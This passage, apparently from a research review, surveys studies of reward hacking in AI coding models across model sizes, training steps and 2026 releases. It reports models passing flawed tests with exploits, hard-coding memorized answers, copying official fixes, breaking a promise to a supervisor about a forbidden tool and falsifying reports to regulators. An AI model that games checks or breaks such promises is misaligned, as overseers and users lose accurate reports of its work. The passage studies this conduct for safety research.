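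Comparisons like these vary more than capability, because companies train their models on different data, with different amounts of reinforcement learning and different efforts to prevent cheating. Beigi and colleagues came closer to varying capability alone by giving the same training to three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than about 10% of the complete ones. After training, the hack rate was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for the 7-billion model and 65% for the 14-billion model. They describe this as a threshold below which visible hacking hardly appears, but with only three sizes, it could also be a steep, smooth rise. Llama and OLMo models of about the same size as the middle one had hack rates between 45% and 50%, so the result was not limited to Qwen models.

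In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern. They asked coding agents to build 30 complete programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but hidden tests used those features in combination, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering separately, and a hidden test would need both in one query. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as ranked by a general knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden results was smaller.

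The studies conflict partly because they count different things. In SpecBench, deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from features that worked alone but not together. One database passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points, because its parts didn't share information. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate hacking. It would not count as a hack under Beigi and colleagues' definition either, because it passed more than a tenth of the complete tests. Weaker programmers write more half-working software, so the SpecBench gap partly measures incompetence.

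The two studies also cover different ranges of ability. The smallest model in the training experiment was probably too weak to find and carry out the exploits reliably. The agents in SpecBench were far beyond that point, so extra capability mostly helped them do the work properly. This is consistent with hacking first rising with capability, then falling as models get better at doing the tasks honestly. Nobody has yet tested this with one family of models on one set of tasks across the whole range, so the rise and fall remains an inference from two different experiments.

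Even the falling part of the curve depends on the tasks staying the same. In SpecBench, the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program length. Developers who give stronger models longer projects could therefore see no improvement.

### More training of the same model

The cleanest evidence on optimization pressure comes from training one model further while keeping its tasks and grader the same. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started with a model that already gave many wrong answers that its automatic checker accepted, so it had no exploit left to discover. Over only 20 rounds of training with 16 answers each, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56% to 98%. All five repeats showed the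 same changes.

A model that has not yet learned the exploit may learn honest work first. In Beigi and colleagues' run with the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of complete tests it passed peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its score on the flawed tests rose to 86%. The true score followed a similar rise and fall in the 2022 experiment by Gao and his co-authors. The order also matches the toy model in which a rarer but higher-reward exploit overtakes honest work late in training.

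Repeated search can apply similar pressure without any training. One coding agent in SpecBench wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line program that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search software kept the second version because it scored higher on the visible tests. More search did not reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden scores, and the worst gaps often grew as the search continued.

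The best evidence from a production model is the o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They suspected that stating the grader's preferences in a prompt would look like a test, so they trained the belief into the model instead. They made two copies of each version of o3 and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed.

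Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it could not finish the job without that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

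The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had seen any documents. In a second test, where a model could falsify reports to regulators, the difference was also small for the early version and large for the late version.

Skill probably grew along with training, so the experiment isolates optimization pressure less cleanly than it seems to. A later version might be better at absorbing or remembering the documents, but if that were the whole explanation, its response to every authority should have grown. In separate tests of coding style, the researchers set the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law against one another in pairs. The grader's influence grew during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between the other three changed much less. The researchers also tested longer reasoning as an explanation and judged it insufficient.

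This control does not rule out a skill specific to graders. Later versions mentioned the grader's wishes more often in their reasoning and almost never mentioned anyone else's. They may have become better at recognizing when a grader was likely to be present, which is knowledge as well as a product of pressure. The evidence also comes from a single training run without safety training, and the researchers note that other runs could differ.

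Seeking reward and cheating seem to be connected, though a model can do either without the other. For example, a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about its grader. Højmark and colleagues applied the same measurement to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In the test of one coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

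### Models released in the second half of 2026

Some of the newest models cheat much less than the ones just before them. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI examined successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. An agent can cheat by looking up the official fix in the project's saved history. AI judges counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed a deliberate exploit that mattered to the grade. The table gives the share of passed tasks with at least one violation.

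| Developer | Earlier model | Middle model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rise came mostly from tasks on which the older model had not cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on 70 tasks where GPT-5.1 did not, and the reverse was true of one task.

A small part of the later fall comes from how the rates are calculated. They include only tasks that a model passed, so a task drops out when a model stops copying the fix and fails instead. But Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the tasks in the comparison and cheated on 4 of them, while Fable 5 had cheated on 24 of the same 36. GPT-6 Astra passed only 8 fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it must have completed most of the tasks on which Sol had cheated without cheating itself.

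Greater capability could explain that, since a model that can do the repair has less need to look up the answer. The developers may also have trained their models against this kind of cheating. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the result to better alignment, because the test setups differed and some may have given agents easier access to the project history or the internet. *Coding or Cheating?* likewise reports that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had noticed in earlier ones, although Fable 5.1's 11% suggests that some remains.

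On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, cheating was rarer and the pattern less consistent. OpenAI's rate rose from 1% with GPT-5.5 to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's rate rose from 1.5% with Fable 5 to 3% with Fable 5.1, a difference of about one task.
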